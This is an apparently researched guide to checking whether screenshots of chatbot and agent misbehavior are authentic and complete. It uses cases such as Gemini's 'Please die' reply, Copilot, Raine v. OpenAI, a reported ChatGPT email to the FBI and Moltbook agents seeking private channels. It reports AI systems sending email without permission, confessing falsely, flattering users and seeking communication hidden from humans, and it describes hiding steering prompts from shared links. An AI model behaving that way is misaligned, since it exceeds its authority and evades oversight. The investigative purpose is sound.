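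ChatGPT has at some point warned viewers of a shared chat that its creator had used custom instructions. In *Bug when editing the first prompt in a continued conversation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described trying to remove this warning by continuing the chat and sharing it again. The warning remained, apparently because ChatGPT stored a marker with the conversation. OpenAI's current page on sharing doesn't mention any such warning. Seeing the warning shows a viewer that hidden instructions existed but not what they were, and its absence is very weak evidence that there were none.

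Google's rule about Gems is more helpful, because a Gem's name appears even when its creator withholds the instructions. A name like "Rude Grandpa" would suggest that rude replies came from those instructions, though a creator who wanted to mislead people could choose an unremarkable name.

### Can anyone fake a link?

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs gathered transcripts of AI misbehavior that people had posted on X. They treated shared links as highly reliable evidence because they "cannot be doctored or faked". That claim is nearly right about the wording of a chatbot's reply. None of the four companies describes a way for users to type their own text into the chatbot's side of a shared conversation, so a forger would have to find a flaw in the company's software or break into its servers.

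A shared link can still mislead readers when it shows the chatbot's real output. Someone could tell Harrow to repeat the sentence "Heart patients should throw away their pills" and then share only the reply, so readers wouldn't know that Harrow was repeating it on request. On Claude, the poster could hide the same instruction in an attached file, which people viewing the link can't open.

Some people have a commercial reason to stage conversations like this. Fortune (2025), crediting Forbes, reported that marketers were discussing how to use Grok's shared chats, which had begun to appear in Google's search results. A business could script a conversation that mentioned its products and share it in the hope of raising its search ranking. It was unclear whether this would work, but Grok's replies in such a conversation would be authentic.

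A shared link is therefore much better evidence that a conversation is authentic than that it reflects ordinary use. This matters for the research by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who wanted to know how AI systems behave in the real world, not just what text they have produced.

### Gemini's message to a student

This distinction was central to the argument over a Gemini conversation in November 2024. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing aging adults, with his sister beside him. Near the end of a long series of questions, Gemini sent the threatening message already mentioned, which called Reddy "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* printed it in full.

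A screenshot of that paragraph alone would have convinced few careful readers. One member of the Tom's Hardware forum wrote in the thread *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that, without the preceding prompt, it was easy to imagine how a user might have goaded the chatbot. The member found the case much more alarming after seeing Reddy's prompt, which looked like an ordinary homework question.

The conversation had a public link. HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student ‘You’re A Burden, Please Die’* reported that the page was still available on Google's own website, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, recorded the address. The link established that Gemini had produced the message and let readers search the visible conversation for a provocation. They found pasted coursework.

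Google then confirmed the output, telling CBS News that the response broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. In a second statement, posted on X and quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google called it "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the chat. The page on Google's server and Google's admission left no good reason to doubt that the message was authentic.

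It was still unclear whether something hidden had caused the reply. CBS News reported that people on Reddit and other forums suspected Reddy of manipulating Gemini. He said he had done nothing to incite the reply, and Google didn't answer CBS's specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a response.

The forum member who had found the case alarming later pointed to supposed evidence that Reddy had given Gemini extra prompts by voice. Readers elsewhere had noticed the stray word "Listen" in his last message and wondered whether it marked a spoken instruction. A more ordinary explanation is that Reddy copied the word from a quiz website along with the rest of the text, since some of these sites put it on a button that reads the question aloud.

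A more serious problem is that a shared chat can omit the instructions that shaped it. SEOZoom's *Gemini AI* describes tests by Giuseppe Liguori, chief technology officer of the company, which sells search-marketing software. He told Gemini to make false statements in an aggressive tone, deleted the messages containing those instructions, and shared the rest. The shared page showed Gemini naming an entertainer as a head of state and wishing death on humans, apparently without prompting.

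If that account is accurate, Liguori had in effect doctored a link. Gemini had written every reply on the page, but the conversation had never taken place in the form that viewers saw. The article is somewhat careless, however. It describes an instruction about Jim Carrey and the US presidency, then a result about the television presenter Pippo Baudo and the Italian presidency. SEOZoom cites no outside confirmation of the flaw and no evidence that Reddy used it. Liguori also assumed much of what he wanted to show, because he relied on his belief that a language model would hardly ever produce such a hostile message without precise instructions.

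Google's current rules don't clearly rule out the trick. A Gemini link stops working if the user deletes part of the chat after creating it, but Google's page doesn't cover deleting messages before creating the link. An investigator with a Gemini account could test this in a few minutes.

Other readers accepted that Reddy had done nothing unusual and tried to explain the message. *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes two short theories. One is that the long run of repetitive questions resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI snaps, and Gemini's model continued the pattern. The other is that Gemini produced an example of verbal abuse because some of Reddy's exam questions were about abuse. Readers could base both theories on the linked conversation, but they couldn't use it to determine which was right.

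PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* describes screenshots in which another user's follow-up message drew more hostile drafts from Gemini, with results that varied by account and over time. These screenshots provide little evidence about how the first threat came about. Gemini's links let visitors continue someone else's chat. If this user did so, the threatening message was already part of the input, and more hostility would be a natural continuation.

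Reddy's account is more likely than the manipulation theories. The visible messages fit it, and nobody produced a deleted instruction. Google did not mention a trick, though it had an obvious motive to do so if it had found one, but reluctance to discuss a user's data could also explain its silence. Google called the response "isolated" without saying how many conversations it had searched, so its statement does not show how often Gemini wrote such things.

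### What a link costs the poster

Honest people have good reasons not to publish a link. OpenAI once let users make shared chats appear in search engines, then withdrew the option. Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* quotes the company's explanation that the option gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Anthropic asks search engines not to list Claude's shared pages, but warns that it can't remove copies made by archives or other visitors. An archived copy protects an investigator against later changes, but it also takes control away from the poster, so the investigator should ask before making one public.

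A poster can show a Claude chat to an investigator without putting it on the open web. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* explains that users can invite someone by email to view a chat, and that a forwarded invitation won't open for anyone else. The investigator sees the creator's name and all messages up to the moment of sharing, but still not the attached files. The drawback is that the public has to trust the investigator's report.

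### Records that go further than a link

Five other records can support or replace a link. The table ranks them by how much an outsider could establish from them, assuming the poster and the company cooperate.

| Record, strongest first | What it costs the poster in privacy | Can an ordinary user supply it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's logs | The company's staff read the chat and may comment on it publicly | Only by asking the company, which may refuse |
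| Cryptographic proof of a web session | Little, because the poster can hide selected parts | Rarely; it takes special software and a willing verifier |
| Screen recording made under supervision | The poster's name, settings and the titles of other chats may appear | Yes |
| Account data export | A great deal if the poster hands over the whole file, which covers other conversations too | Yes, on most personal accounts |
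| Text watermark | Nothing beyond the reply itself | Only if the provider adds a watermark and offers a way to detect it |

**Provider logs**, the company's own records, can cover more than any other record. They may contain the reply, the time, the exact model, the system prompt, the user's instructions and the discarded replies. Google's logs might have ended the argument about Reddy if they showed whether he had deleted any messages before sharing, but Google published only its conclusions.

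Outsiders still have to trust a company that has an interest in the answer. The poster can reduce this problem by sending the company the link with written permission to discuss the chat, and by asking which model replied, whether any standing instructions applied, and whether the user had edited or deleted messages. Privacy law in some countries also gives people a right to a copy of their data. Speed matters because companies don't keep everything. xAI says it removes deleted conversations and private chats from its systems within 30 days, except data it has separated from the account or must keep for safety, security or legal reasons.

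An employer may also have records. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can see which chats people have shared and view sharing activity in an audit log. These records could confirm when an employee created a link, even if the employee later turned it off.

**Cryptographic proof of a web session.** A browser connects to a chatbot's website using a protocol called TLS. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and then the browser and server agree on secret keys. They use these keys to encrypt each message and attach a tag that would reveal any change made on the way.

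This convinces the user that the text came from the chatbot's server, but it doesn't convince anybody else. The user's browser has the same keys as the server, so a dishonest user could write a false reply, compute a valid tag for it and present the result as a recording. TLSNotary and DECO are two systems designed to close this gap. In outline, they work like this:

1. The user's software and an independent verifier each hold part of the secret key for the session. Neither has enough to produce a valid tag alone.
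2. They carry out the necessary calculations together, without showing each other their parts. The chatbot's server sees what looks like one ordinary visitor.
3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the user commits to that exact data before learning enough about the key to forge an alternative.
4. The user then reveals chosen parts of the reply and proves that they match the data received. Passwords and private passages can stay hidden.

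The poster can do this even after the chatbot misbehaves, because the chat is normally still in the account's history and the poster can load it again through the special software. The result shows that the provider's server sent the text, even if the provider won't comment. Outsiders must trust that the verifier didn't help the poster cheat, but an investigator can easily be sure of this by acting as the verifier.

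A session proof adds very little when a conversation has a working public link, because anyone who opens the link already has a protected connection to the provider. Session proofs are more useful for a chat that the poster wants to keep mostly private, or for preserving evidence that the poster may later delete. Like links, they let the poster reveal the shocking reply and hide the messages that led to it, so an investigator should insist on seeing the whole conversation, with only clearly marked private details removed.

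**Supervised screen recording.** During the screen recording or video call described earlier, the poster can open the settings and show the custom instructions and saved memories, which a shared link leaves out.

However, the recording shows only the settings at the time it is made. Ines could delete Dr. Crane's instructions on Tuesday and record an innocent-looking settings page on Wednesday. A session proof of that page would have the same flaw. Even so, a supervised recording is usually the best choice, because it requires neither the company's help nor special software, and the poster can show private material without handing over a file.

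**Account data export.** An export is a copy of the data that the provider has saved for an account. ChatGPT's export includes custom instructions, and OpenAI tells users that earlier versions of their instructions continue to appear in the chat history until they clear the old conversations. The export may therefore contain the instructions that applied on the day in question, even if the user has since changed them.

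The file also lists each shared conversation with the link's ID, the conversation's ID, the title and whether the creator chose to be anonymous, according to OpenAI's *Data Export*. An investigator can use the two IDs to match a public link to the full conversation and see whether the link shows only part of it, and what it left out.

OpenAI doesn't promise that exports keep discarded replies. The user who described the warning about custom instructions also wrote that an export shows the chain of messages leading to a given point, which may not include abandoned branches. ChatGPT's exports have in the past stored a conversation as a tree, with a regenerated reply as a second branch from the same question, but the format could change. The simplest test is to regenerate a few replies in a spare account, export the data and look for the original replies.

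Anyone can alter an export, because it reaches the user as ordinary files. Changing a reply in a text editor takes less skill than editing a web page. Inconsistent times or a missing message may expose a careless forgery, but a careful forger can avoid both. An export is much better evidence if the investigator watches the poster download it from the provider and open it immediately. The poster can then search for the relevant conversation and keep the rest private. OpenAI doesn't offer exports from ChatGPT Business workspaces.

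A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Google's SynthID has a version for Gemini's text. The pattern is in the words, so it can survive a screenshot, and an investigator can type out the text and test it for the watermark.

One common watermark design uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, called green and red, at every step. The software then nudges the model toward green tokens. Ordinary writing has about 50 percent green tokens, while watermarked text might have 70 percent. A 200-token reply without a watermark would average about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5). A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average, and the probability of reaching it by chance is less than one in ten million.

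Short replies are much harder to judge. In a 20-token reply, 70 percent means 14 green tokens, and ordinary writing has at least that many about 6 percent of the time. The reply in Ines's screenshot is even shorter. Many viral screenshots show a single startling sentence, so a watermark provides little evidence of where they came from.

A strong watermark result would show that the text probably came from a system using that watermark's key, but not who asked for it or what the earlier messages were. A weak result could mean that a human wrote the text, that somebody rephrased it, or that the chatbot was reciting text word for word. When a user dictates the exact words, the model can rarely choose the tokens that the watermark favors, so even an authentic reply may carry hardly any watermark.

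## Recovering the instructions and messages that the screenshot hides

After confirming that the chatbot wrote the reply, an investigator needs to find out what prompted it. Posters may not supply everything the investigator first asked for, but clues in the visible text can suggest more specific questions.

| Hidden cause | What it can change | Possible trace in the image | Question for the poster |
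|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt written by a business | Permitted topics, tone, claims about the business | A brand name, or an abrupt return to one subject | Which website or app was this? |
| Custom instructions | Character, bluntness, length, format | A strong voice that the question didn't invite | What did your instructions contain that day? |
| Memory | Facts and opinions that the reply takes for granted | A personal detail missing from the question | What had the chatbot saved about you? |
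| Customized version, such as a Gem | Any of the above | An unfamiliar name at the top of the screen | Who made this version, and what is its address? |
| Earlier messages | Subject, tone, readiness to agree | "As I said", or a reply much stranger than the question | What was the first message in this chat? |
| Attachment or retrieved web page | The facts in the reply, sometimes its wording | Source links, or oddly specific details | Which files or pages had the chatbot opened? |
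| Cropping | Only what the viewer gets to read | A sentence or list that begins partway through | Can you send the uncropped image? |

A trace of hidden instructions or messages in a screenshot is a reason to ask about them, but the lack of one is little evidence that there were none. For example, the note about Ines in Harrow's memory may have no visible effect except a missing warning, which nobody would notice.

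According to OpenAI, turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't disconnect any apps, so a poster who reports that memory was off may still have given the chatbot access to their email. It is better to ask about memory and connected apps separately.

### Characters and customized versions

Telling a model to play a character can make it more or less careful. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2 to 70.9 percent on one standard test. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned character at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the models without a character. If Harrow behaves similarly, Dr. Crane's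 instructions had most of their effect early in the chat, and Ines's own requests for crueler answers may have had more influence by the end.

The poster may not know about the instructions. People open Gems that strangers have made, and they chat with assistants on shopping or banking sites without seeing what the business wrote. Suppose a pharmacy builds its assistant on Harrow's model and tells it to recommend the pharmacy's own supplements. A customer who posts the result can truthfully say they gave it no instructions. The investigator should then ask the pharmacy's assistant the same question, since Harrow's own app has a different system prompt.

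Like Full Fact, most researchers test models through the API, the channel for developers, which can bypass the consumer app's system prompt and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compares the API with the apps, notes that testers almost never use the interface in which people have these conversations. Most of the experiments below also used the API, so their figures show that hidden context can have large effects but can't be taken as rates for the ChatGPT or Gemini apps.

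### How much memory changes a reply

The effect researchers have measured most often is sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

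Each model answered without any context, then with a student's full conversation history, and then with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
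| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalize had more effect than the facts in the profile. Sycophancy still rose when the conversations had nothing to do with the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An investigator therefore can't dismiss an earlier chat just because it was about something else.

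The study has limits. The participants were all students, and the replies were graded by another model, which matched the majority of three human graders 81.5 percent of the time. The researchers also had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't expose their memory features through the API.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a reason why memory can do more harm than a full history. They generated short conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, and fed them to three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They then asked a model a question on which that belief would mislead it, and counted how often it switched from the correct answer it had given without any context to the user's answer.

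On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7 percent of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2 percent when it had Mem0's notes instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6 to 40.2 percent. On questions about science and medicine, GPT-5.2's rate rose far less, from 1.1 percent to at most 3.7.

The memory systems kept the user's opinion and dropped the chatbot's correction. In an invented example, a user tells Harrow that antibiotics cure flu, Harrow explains that they don't, and the memory records "User believes antibiotics cure flu." The next conversation starts from that note. Very little text is needed, since Mem0 supplied an average of 47 tokens on the moral questions. When the user had conceded the mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. It is therefore worth asking a poster whether they ever argued with the chatbot about the subject, even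 months before.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, from tests that put invented memories into the system prompts of 18 models. In the median model, irrelevant memories intruded on 53 percent of the questions designed to provoke this, and saved beliefs produced sycophancy on 97.8 percent of another set. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4 and 59 percent.

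These numbers are easy to misread because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a question as failed if any one of three replies was bad. If each reply independently has a 22 percent chance of being bad, the chance that all three are fine is 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78, or about 47 percent, so the model fails about 53 percent of the questions even though most of its replies are acceptable. A control on the intrusion questions is better evidence that memory caused the failures. When the researchers randomly shuffled the memories among those questions, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level.

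### Long conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) took 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm from using chatbots. It replayed them to current models and used another model to grade each new reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0 percent of replies failed to discourage self-harm if the tested model received only the excerpt, compared with 41.1 percent if it also received 350 earlier messages. The grading model's judgments matched human judgments about 78 percent of the time.

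A longer chat history makes some models' replies worse, but not all. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played a withdrawn, depressed user named Lee and talked with ChatGPT for 116 turns, until Lee was convinced that reality was a simulation. The team then sent five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it, and human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly, and some of their replies took responsibility for earlier missteps in the chat that another model had written.

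A screenshot's place in the conversation also matters. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated user's slide into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the messages as a possible mental health problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Opus 4.1 made the same change abruptly on day 21. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. A screenshot of Claude Opus 4.1 from day 15 would make it look oblivious, while one from day 25 would make it look alert. However, the study ran only one conversation per model, so a model might change on a different day in a second run.

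A long history doesn't fully explain a bad reply either. Moore and colleagues found that 50.3 percent of GPT-4o's new replies were delusional, compared with 86.2 percent of the replies in the original logs, about two-thirds of which GPT-4o had written. They had expected a gap because they chose those stretches of conversation for their harmful replies. The original replies were presumably that bad partly by chance, which restoring the context can't reproduce.

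### Copilot's reply about suicide

Companies often respond to an embarrassing screenshot by pointing to what it leaves out. In February 2024, Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that maybe he didn't, and added a devil emoji. Davalos and Bass (2024) report in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that Microsoft looked into this and similar posts and blamed a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". The company said that people using the service as intended would not see such replies. Fraser answered that he had done nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky".

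Fraser had shared the full conversation, so outsiders could compare both statements with it. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* found some support for Microsoft. Fraser sent more than two dozen questions on assorted topics in a single message, apparently to confuse the chatbot. He also implied that Copilot had already identified itself as the Joker, the Batman villain, although he had never asked about the character.

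But Fraser had opened by asking Copilot not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks. All six of its replies contained them, and one mocked him for the phobia. A Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder had made much the same request, and Copilot used more emojis and said it didn't care whether they lived or died. The two requests are so alike that one user may have copied the other, which makes the second case weaker as independent evidence, but it still suggests that the hostility didn't depend on Fraser's later questions.

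Microsoft was right that Fraser was, at least in part, testing the chatbot. But the company did not identify which of his messages got around which safeguard, and a request to leave out emojis is hard to call an attack, since someone who really had panic attacks could type the same words. Fraser's record doesn't show how often Copilot behaved this way with people in distress, but it undermines the claim that such people were safe.

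Microsoft's version still spread as fact. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the replies to "prompt injection techniques" in a summary marked as AI-generated. Prompt injection means slipping text into a model's input to override its instructions, and Fraser had denied using any such trick. Investigators who consult an incident database should check whose account it repeats.

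### "Incomplete screenshots" of health advice

In January 2026, Google responded to criticism of its AI Overviews by saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". The Guardian had run health-related searches and shown the resulting Overviews to charities and medical experts. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, one Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. An expert at Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that it could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another Overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google said that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice.

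Whether a missing part matters depends on the complaint. The advice about fat is wrong, and a link to a good hospital's website doesn't correct it. Only a retraction in the missing text could do that, and Google didn't claim there was one. The complaint about liver tests depends more on what the screenshot hides. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports that the Overview gave many normal ranges without allowing for a patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. A cropped image can't prove that the Overview left this caveat out, because it might be just below the edge.

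The Guardian could have answered the objection by publishing captures of the whole page with every collapsed section opened. Google could have named the screenshots it meant and supplied the missing text, if it still had it. Searching again could not settle the question, because the same search produced different summaries drawn from different sources, as the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, found. For an AI Overview, those sources are the main hidden context, and an investigator should save them with the summary.

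### The chats in Raine v. OpenAI

A serious dispute over missing context concerns Adam Raine, a California student who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI, accusing ChatGPT of coaching him, and quoted from his chats in their complaint. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that these were "selective portions of his chats that require more context", but did not call them forged.

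Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that a "full reading" of the record shows ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. OpenAI also claimed that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. PC Gamer adds that, according to the filing, Raine told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him.

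These facts bear mainly on why he died, not on whether particular replies were dangerous. When judging the replies, a long history of suicidal thoughts may count against the company, because it means the chatbot had received clear warnings. The 100 referrals are hard to interpret without knowing how many messages were about suicide and what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. OpenAI's count would include a reply that gives a helpline number and then continues a harmful discussion.

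At first the public could check very little of this, because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that the court would decide. The family's choice suggests they did not fear the wider context, though it doesn't show what that context contains.

Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told the Senate he believed that OpenAI's systems had flagged the chats for self-harm while the company did nothing (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Only OpenAI's internal records, which the family could not access, could confirm this.

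### When steering excuses a model

Hidden context helps explain an output but doesn't always excuse it. Harrow's reply to Ines is excusable because she asked for a cruel quack. Suppose instead that a man with heart disease asks a sincere question about his pills, and Harrow leaves out the usual warning because its memory records that he finds warnings tiresome. The memory shaped this reply, but it doesn't excuse it, because he never asked for bad advice and the product was working as its makers designed it.

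Default memory, long chats and connected apps are part of ordinary use, so a company can't treat them as tampering. Even an unusual context may affect many people. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its report of more than 900 million users. If those are weekly users, the estimate covers about 630,000 people. It uses a broad definition and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, but a model that fails in conversations with such people has a fault worth fixing.

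Giving other models the same context can show whether a better reply was possible. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant received the same 116 turns of delusional conversation as the three models that got worse, but they became more careful, so the history didn't force a bad reply. The context is a much stronger excuse if the user dictated the words, because almost any chatbot would have repeated them.

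When a business wrote the hidden instructions, the user is not to blame, and the business and the model's developer may share responsibility. If the pharmacy's assistant pushes supplements on a heart patient, the caption "This pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice" may be accurate, but "Harrow gives dangerous advice" needs further evidence. Harrow's developer may still be at fault if Harrow follows instructions it should refuse.

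A user's breach of the company's rules is a weaker excuse for a chatbot's misbehavior than it sounds, because prohibiting a use doesn't make it rare. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI pointed out in the Raine case that its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. That may matter to a court, but people in a crisis will predictably write to a chatbot about it whatever the terms of service say.

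A weakness that a tester provokes deliberately may be one that other users run into by accident, so the fair course is to publish the finding along with the conditions that produced it, as in "Told to play a doctor who hates modern medicine, Harrow advised a character to throw away heart pills." If the poster can't or won't supply the conditions, the publisher should state in the caption that they are unknown.

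## Checking screenshots of what an AI agent did

An AI agent uses tools on a person's behalf, for example to send email, edit files or publish posts. People often use a screenshot of an agent to support a claim about what it did, not just what it wrote. Such claims can be easier to check because actions leave records outside the conversation. An email leaves a copy in the sender's mailbox and another on the recipient's server, a code change appears in a project's file history, and a website's server logs the requests it receives.

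An investigator also has to establish whether the act happened and whether a machine or a person decided on it. Suppose Ines connects an AI agent called Harrow to her email account, then posts a screenshot in which Harrow writes that it has sent her unfinished novel to a publisher. Perhaps no email went out, or Ines sent it herself. She may have told Harrow to send it and forgotten, or clicked a button to approve it without reading the message. Harrow acted without permission only if none of these is true, but the screenshot could look the same in every case.

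### The email to the FBI

On September 20, 2026, X user Katie Miller shared screenshots of a Reddit discussion in which someone claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that her post had more than 8.2 million views and that no independent evidence confirmed the email.

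The main evidence was the chatbot's own account of what it had done. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, ChatGPT wrote that it had "crossed a serious line". It had supposedly searched the user's Gmail for FBI contacts, written an email, sent it and received a "SENT" confirmation. It also wrote that this didn't prove anyone had received or read the email, and that it would not send, forward or delete anything again without explicit instructions.

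The original Reddit post was deleted, but archived screenshots and comments survive. The deletion is weak evidence either way, since a hoaxer might want to avoid questions and an honest user might regret telling strangers about an email to the FBI. It also makes it harder to find the poster, who is the only person who could check the mailbox.

ChatGPT can connect to Gmail, contrary to one commenter who called the story fake because ChatGPT "cannot do anything besides chat with you". But permission to read a mailbox doesn't necessarily include permission to send from it. OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026) describes a flaw that let ChatGPT send messages on a Mac without approval. The entry is an AI-generated summary about a different connection, so it makes the Gmail claim only slightly more plausible. The word "SENT" also fits the claim, because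 Gmail's programming interface gives sent messages that label. But a hoaxer who knew the interface could have included it, and a model could have picked it up from technical documentation.

Several records could settle the matter:

| Record | Did the email go out? | Did ChatGPT send it, and on whose decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The copy in Gmail's Sent folder | Yes, if the user opens it in front of an investigator | The technical headers may show whether it came through the programming interface or Gmail's own website |
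| The copy that the FBI received | Yes, and the FBI can check Google's cryptographic signature | The same headers may help, but the signature doesn't identify who decided |
| The Google account's list of connected apps | No | It shows what ChatGPT is allowed to do now, which may differ from what it could do on the day |
| The full ChatGPT conversation, with its record of tool use | Probably, if it includes Gmail's response | It may show whether the user requested or approved the email |
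| OpenAI's logs | Probably, and the user can't edit them | They may show the request to Gmail and the messages before it |

The user could check the Sent folder in under a minute. An empty folder wouldn't disprove the claim, because the user or the agent could have deleted the email. If the email is there, the user could still have written to the FBI themselves and blamed the chatbot. The best evidence would be an email whose time and text match a request in ChatGPT's record of tool use, together with every earlier message in the chat and the user's custom instructions and memory. Those could show that the agent was following an instruction such as "report anything suspicious to the authorities."

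### Why a confession is weak evidence

People give weight to a human confession because the person normally remembers the act and has something to lose by admitting it, but neither reason applies to a chatbot. If the model's input includes Gmail's response, the confession may paraphrase it accurately, but the response itself would be better evidence. If the input contains only an angry accusation, the model may confess to something that never happened, as Google's AI did to Geo.tv's reporters.

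An investigator could measure this with a spare email account. Suppose Harrow can read the account but can't send from it, and the investigator starts each of 100 new chats with "You emailed my boss without asking me!" Harrow apologizes for sending the email in 60 of them. In another 100 chats, the investigator makes the same accusation after Harrow has sent an email, and it apologizes in 90. In this invented case, Harrow confesses somewhat more often when it has sent an email, but it also confesses in most of the chats where it hasn't.

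A model's explanation of why it acted is even weaker evidence. The phrase "crossed a serious line" is typical of apologies and doesn't show what led to the email, if there was one. The promise to behave better can influence later replies only while it remains in the model's input, and it doesn't change what the connected app is allowed to do, so a worried user would do better to disconnect Gmail.

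An admission from the company is much stronger evidence, because its staff can check records. In *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, Kenst (2026), who does developer relations work for the email service Mailinator, describes an unexpected email from OpenAI. OpenAI said one of its models had found a Mailinator access token, which works like a password for software, in a public code repository and had used it. OpenAI copied him in because it thought he might know whom to contact. The email identified the Mailinator domain involved, so Mailinator could search its own logs for the same activity. The public has only Kenst's account and a redacted screenshot of the email, but OpenAI and Mailinator have separate records and could contradict him if he were wrong.

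### Three viral screenshots from Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a person's computer and accounts, sometimes on a schedule. Humans could read the site, but only agents were meant to post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents asked for private channels or a language humans couldn't read.

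Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a post quoted in Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, he wrote that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Reason (2026) adds that the agent proposing a new language belonged to a man marketing an app that lets AIs message each other.

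The missing post raises doubt about whether the act happened at all. But someone could have deleted it before Stewart looked, and Reason writes more cautiously that it "may have never existed". The marketing links raise doubt about who decided to post, because they give the owners a motive to stage the posts. They don't prove that the owners did so, since an agent that helps someone build a messaging app might bring up messaging anyway. Stewart's tracing is still enough to reject the screenshots as evidence of agents plotting on their own, because that claim needs some reason to rule out the owners.

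Finding a post on Moltbook itself would not have proved that an agent wrote it. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Huamani (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz could pose as any agent and edit any post. Nagli also found no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Moltbook fixed the security holes with his help, but the most famous screenshots date from its first days. A Moltbook page from that time was therefore much weaker evidence than a chatbot's shared link.

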